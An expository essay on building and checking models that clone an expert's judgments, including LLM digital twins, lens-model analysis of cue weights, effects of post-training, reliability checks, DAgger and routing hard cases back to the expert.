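Twins given 500 of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, but their answers correlated better with people's real answers. Correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. If two people answer 2 and 4, twins that both answer 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair gets the order right.

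The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and tended to answer factual questions perfectly. If a twin corrects an expert's mistakes, it fails to reproduce her verdicts in those cases.

A third study falls in between. *Synthetic Personalities* built twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy, again measured by distance, was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, far above the 0.20 in the American study. More information helped, with diminishing returns, and the person's raw answers worked better than a written summary of them. The held-out questions came from the same survey, so the twins had probably seen answers to many related questions.

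Much of the disagreement between the studies may arise because twins did best when predicting attitudes from other attitudes and poorly when predicting behavior in unfamiliar experiments and games. Newer models don't seem to account for the difference, since Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.23. This suggests collecting an expert's judgments of cases like the ones her clone will face, even if she has already given a long interview.

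Researchers could also check a twin's weights. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) proposes building twins of customers, having the twins choose between products that differ in several attributes, and estimating from those choices the weight each twin gives each attribute. If the customers also chose between the same products, an analyst could compare their weights with the twins', as Weller and Barkett did with the court.

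### How post-training changes the weights

Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the same model given no personal information than to the people they were meant to copy. A clone's judgments therefore depend heavily on the underlying model's policy, which depends on post-training.

*Represented but misread* examined this with the lens model equation. It compared six base models with their post-trained versions on several tasks, including telling whether a person or an AI had written a short German chat message. Students wrote 61 of the 300 messages. One regression predicted the true author from 34 text properties, such as word length and the number of adjectives, and another predicted how strongly the model favored the answer "AI".

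Matching (G) between the two regressions was about −0.5 to −0.6 for most of the post-trained models, so they weighted the cues roughly backward. For most of the base models, it was closer to zero, between −0.28 and −0.04. For example, the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B took long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the students used more of both than the AI systems did. The base version hardly responded to either cue.

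The models' internal states contained the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of message, but their answers didn't reflect it. A simple classifier that read those states could separate the two kinds well, both before and after post-training. Post-training can also improve the weighting. When the task was to identify fake hotel reviews, G rose from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3 8B, although it fell from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B.

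These models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and not all of them followed the pattern. Qwen3's base model already weighted the chat cues backward, and OLMo 2 had a positive G after its first stage of post-training. Many models also gave the same yes-or-no answer to nearly every message, so the analysis uses the probabilities behind the answers. G here compares a model with the truth instead of with a person. Still, a clone prompted with the officer's scored files depends on how the underlying model weights cues. If the developer replaces that model with a new version, the clone may weight references differently even though her files and the prompt are unchanged.

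A little training may be enough to cause such a change. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Most base models already followed hints in plain text. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a hint, a base model began following them in chat as well.

Correct examples can also teach a model to weight cues wrongly. In another experiment, *Represented but misread* added 1,994 correctly labeled judgments about who had written news articles to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The fine-tuned model became better at recognizing AI-written newspaper and textbook passages. But on the chat messages, it favored "AI" more strongly for the students' messages than for the AI-written ones, because some cues that indicate AI writing in news are signs of a human writer in chat.

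## How can a clone be checked and corrected?

The fine-tuned model got better at spotting AI-written news but worse at judging chat messages, and a test made up only of news would not have revealed the decline. A check therefore needs to cover the kinds of cases the clone will judge. It also needs to allow for some disagreement with the expert, because no clone can predict an expert's random lapses.

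### How closely could any clone match the expert?

The analyst can estimate how consistent the admissions officer is by having her score some files twice, far enough apart that she doesn't remember them. Suppose her two sets of scores correlate at 0.80. If her lapses are random, 80% of the variation in her scores comes from a stable policy and 20% from lapses. A clone that captured the whole policy would have no lapses of its own, so it would correlate with her scores at √0.80, or about 0.89.

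Her linear clone correlates with her scores at 0.81, so it explains about 65% (0.81²) of their variation. Another 15% is stable but not captured by the clone, perhaps because she combines cues nonlinearly or responds to something the analyst didn't code. If her two sets of scores had correlated at only 0.65, more work on the equation could not have improved the clone.

This check needs more repeated files than researchers often use. The Bowling Green salary study that Doherty and colleagues describe used 25 repeated profiles. With 25 repeats, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.91, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the officer's clone was missing anything. With 100 repeats, the interval narrows to between 0.72 and 0.86. Those 100 repeats would take the officer between 80 minutes and two and a half hours at the 40 to 75 judgments an hour that Stewart observed.

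A clone can agree with an expert as often as she agrees with herself and still get important cases wrong. Suppose a loan officer judges the same 1,000 applications twice. Ten come from people with terrible repayment records, whom she always rejects. She gives the same answer both times on 90% of the other 990, so she agrees with herself on 891 + 10 = 901 applications. A clone that approves all ten people with terrible records but matches her on 901 of the other 990 applications (91%) agrees with her just as often.

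The analyst should therefore measure agreement separately for the cases where mistakes do the most harm. A handful of these cases isn't enough, because a clone that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true error rate as high as 14% on them.

### Choosing cases that separate rival policies

Suppose two clones fit the admissions officer's past scores about equally well:

first clone: 60 + 7 × grades + 3 × test

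second clone: 60 + 3 × grades + 7 × test

The clones' scores differ by four times the gap, in standard deviations, between an applicant's grades and test score. If the two cues correlate at 0.8, the difference is typically about 2.5 points, which her lapses easily hide. The analyst can search the archive for applicants whose grades and test scores are at least 1.5 standard deviations apart, for whom the clones differ by six points or more. Since the information in a file grows with the square of the difference, 16 of these files provide about as much information as 90 ordinary ones.

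Only about one applicant in 56 has such a wide gap, so the analyst needs some 900 old files to find 16. A computer can search the files, and the officer's part takes less than half an hour. The same method works for more complicated clones, since the analyst only has to find files on which they disagree. The officer's scores may match neither clone, in which case both need replacing.

The analyst usually has to build cases to look for vetoes. He can take an excellent loan application and make the repayment record worse until the loan officer rejects the application. If the record is on a 100-point scale and he halves the remaining range each time, seven versions will locate a cutoff to within a point. Ten cues take 70 judgments, or one to two hours. Varying one cue at a time won't find a veto on a combination, such as two drugs that are dangerous together. Ten cues form 45 pairs, so it is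 quicker to ask the expert which combinations she would never accept.

### Testing whether a weight comes from a belief

These tests help establish what the expert's policy is, but building a clone that has her values also requires knowing why she holds that policy. The admissions officer may give references a weight of 5 because she believes they predict research performance or because she considers it fair. The analyst can distinguish between these explanations by changing the background facts.

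He first makes 20 pairs of files. The two files in a pair are identical except that one has references two standard deviations better. He shuffles all 40 files so that she is unlikely to notice the pairs, and she scores them. If references have a weight of 5 points per standard deviation, the file with better references should score about ten points higher.

On another day, he asks her to suppose that a large study has found no connection between references and later research, and to score the files again. The ten-point gap should disappear if the weight she gives references comes entirely from her belief about research, and stay at ten if it comes entirely from her conviction about fairness. He also asks her to forecast each applicant's research. If she still forecasts better research from applicants with good references, she hasn't accepted the supposition, and her scores are weak evidence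 about her values.

Suppose her forecasts no longer depend on references, and the gap in her scores falls from 10 points to 4. Her scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a retest correlation of 0.80, so her lapses have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Over 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 7 for the remaining gap and about 2 to 10 for the fall. Both intervals exclude zero, so neither explanation is enough by itself. The best estimate is that 3 of the 5 points of weight came from the belief about research and 2 came from something else.

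That remainder might be the conviction, a habit, or a different belief, such as that good letters predict finishing the degree. The analyst can test the last possibility by changing that fact too. He should also check that the expert's weight for grades stayed the same, because otherwise the instruction changed more than he intended. If letters do stop predicting research one day, he can lower the clone's weight for references to about 2 instead of keeping it at 5 or deleting it. Testing a single cue would take 80 scores and 40 forecasts, or roughly an hour and a half to three hours of her time.

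### Showing people their own policies

The analyst can also show the officer her fitted weights and ask whether she wants to keep them. Psychologists call this *cognitive feedback*. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided such feedback into information about the task (how the cues relate to the outcome), the person's own policy, and how well the two match. Their review suggested that only task information made people more accurate.

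In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992), Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback with no feedback. They had 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win, then return a week later, receive their feedback if they were assigned any, and predict again. Every group that learned about the task did better than the group without feedback. Students who learned only about their own policies did no better than the group without feedback, and adding this information to the task information didn't help either. In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994), Balzer, Hammer and colleagues got the same result with 323 students, and it made little difference whether the feedback came as numbers or graphs. Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar pattern across studies of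 learning.

This is unsurprising under the lens model. The officer can't tell from her own weights of 6, 2 and 5 which of them is wrong. Once she learns that the best weights for predicting research are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1, she knows to rely less on references and more on the test.

Doherty and colleagues say that showing people their own policies works much better than telling them the outcomes of their judgments. That is compatible with Balzer's experiments, because people learn little from outcomes in complex, uncertain tasks and can even judge worse after seeing them.

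A value judgment may have no correct weights to learn, but seeing the weights they use can still help people decide which ones they endorse. For example, a judge who sets bail $2,000 higher for immigrants can't reconsider that difference until he knows about it.

Doherty and colleagues describe a case at the US agency that regulates trucking companies, where identical safety violations had led to different fines depending on the investigator. In 2005, investigators from across the country judged the same cases, and a team fitted a policy to each person's judgments. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed and hadn't known that they weighted the legal criteria differently. They discussed the differences and eventually agreed on a shared model, which the agency distributed on laptops to all its investigators. The investigators chose the new weights deliberately, unlike the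 old ones, though their agreement doesn't prove that the fines are fair.

An analyst who shows the officer the clone's weights should also show their confidence intervals, or she may endorse or disown a weight she never used. If she changes her policy, her old scores don't reflect the new one, so the analyst has to edit the clone's weights by hand or collect new judgments.

### Combining the expert with a model

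An organization can average a person's forecasts with a model's instead of choosing between them. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. In all five, a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. On average, the combination explained 0.09 more of the variance than the better of the two, a 16% increase, which implies that the better one explained about 0.56. They also assessed weighting the two equally.

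Averaging works best when the errors are in opposite directions. If the manager's forecast is ten units too high and the model's is six too low, the average is two too high. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* found that the best weights were closer to equal when the two forecasts fell on opposite sides of actual sales more often.

A clone offers less of this benefit, because it uses only what the expert already uses. Averaging the officer's scores with her clone's halves her departures from the equation. With her residual agreement (C) of 0.10, the average correlates with later research at 0.53, the same as the clone alone. If C were 0.30, the average would reach 0.58, compared with 0.57 for her scores alone and 0.53 for the clone's.

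Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and recommended equal weights for the statistical and judgmental forecasts as the benchmark. They warned that biased or unstructured judgment can reduce accuracy, and that people who combine the forecasts themselves tend to give too much weight to their own. Averaging doesn't save the expert time, because she still has to judge every case.

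Averaging several experts' judgments can do as well as cloning one expert. If the officer's colleagues have the same weights as she does, their lapses are independent, and none of them has any extra knowledge, the average of four of them correlates with later research at 0.50 and the average of ten at 0.52. Larger panels get closer to her clone's 0.53 but never pass it. A panel can pass it if its members' weights are wrong in different ways, or if they share valid knowledge that the cues miss, as Goldberg's panel of 29 psychologists apparently did. But adding people helps only up to a limit, as Seifert and Hadida (2013) found in *On the relative importance of linear model and human judge(s)* when they combined a model with music professionals' forecasts of where pop singles would enter the charts. Averaging ten officers' judgments also requires all ten to read every file for as long as the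 program runs.

### Letting the clone act and asking the expert

The standard correction for clones that take actions is DAgger, which retrains the clone on the expert's labels for situations the clone has reached. Ross and colleagues repeat this over several rounds. The expert can take control for part of the early rounds so that she doesn't spend time labeling situations that only a very bad clone would reach.

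The method assumes that the expert can say what she would do in any situation. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) points out that recorded demonstrations therefore aren't enough. An admissions officer could read a clone's interview so far and suggest the next question, but a driver would find it much harder to look at a still picture and say how far to turn the wheel. Ross and colleagues' guarantee also depends on how well the best available model can imitate the expert in the situations the clones reach. If the model is a weighted sum, it won't learn a veto, however many situations the expert labels.

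Labeling five rounds of 20 interviews, with ten questions each, takes 1,000 judgments, or 13 to 25 hours, plus the time to read the transcripts. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this work by using a larger language model as the expert. It labeled every turn as two small models learned to fix software. The small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, about four points more than with the best alternative training method. But a larger model can replace the admissions officer as the labeler only if it already judges as she does.

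### Handing cases back

An organization can also let the clone handle routine cases and send the rest to the expert. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tried this with a company that sells aluminum to other businesses. They fitted a separate clone to each salesperson's past prices. In an eight-day experiment, salespeople entered a price for each quote. For a random selection of quotes, they then saw their own clone's price and could change the one they had entered. Profit on these quotes was 11% higher than on the others. Even so, many salespeople said the tool might suit their colleagues but their own clients were "different".

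The researchers then used a model of customer demand to estimate profits on 11,621 later quotes under several arrangements.

| Who sets the price | Quotes a salesperson must price | Expected profit compared with salespeople alone |
|---|---|---|
| The clone, always | 0% | +4.9% |
| Whichever a second model expects to earn more | 32% | +7.8% |
| The salesperson if the two prices are far apart, otherwise the clone | 100% | +6.7% |

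The second model tended to send salespeople the quotes that had several items or unusually high or low weights and costs. For the ten less expert salespeople, using the clone added $14.85 per quote and handing some quotes back added another $3.42. For the eight more expert ones, using the clone added $5.21 and handing some quotes back added another $9.17. The more expert group's larger gain from getting quotes back fits the earlier evidence that experts have more knowledge for a clone to lose. However, the second model used records of which prices clients had accepted to learn when to hand quotes back, and no similar records exist for a judgment about who deserves the last place.

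Without outcomes, the clone needs another way to recognize unfamiliar cases. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes methods in which a robot asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. *Physical AI* describes another method, ThriftyDAgger, which trains several policies and has the robot ask for help when the policies disagree or when it seems unlikely to finish its task. *Physical AI* cautions that the method is only as good as its estimates of novelty and risk.

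Clones can agree closely and all be wrong. The linear clone overrated the applicant with 20 papers by about 80 points. If the analyst fitted several such clones, each to a different set of 88 files, their scores for this applicant would typically vary by about six points. With 500 files in each set, the scores would vary by less than three points but still be about 80 points too high. More data therefore makes a check based on disagreement less likely to flag the error.

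Checking whether each cue is within the training range would catch this applicant without any work from the officer. It would miss a new combination of familiar values unless the analyst checked combinations too. No rule that uses only the clone's inputs can catch a broken leg, so somebody has to look at the file. Since people overrule formulas too often, whoever spots something odd should pass the case to the officer instead of adjusting the score.

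The officer can also judge a random sample of the files the clone has handled. Fifty files take her about an hour, but if a problem affects 1% of files, a sample of that size has only a 40% chance of including at least one affected file. A 95% chance requires about 300 files, which would take her four to seven and a half hours.
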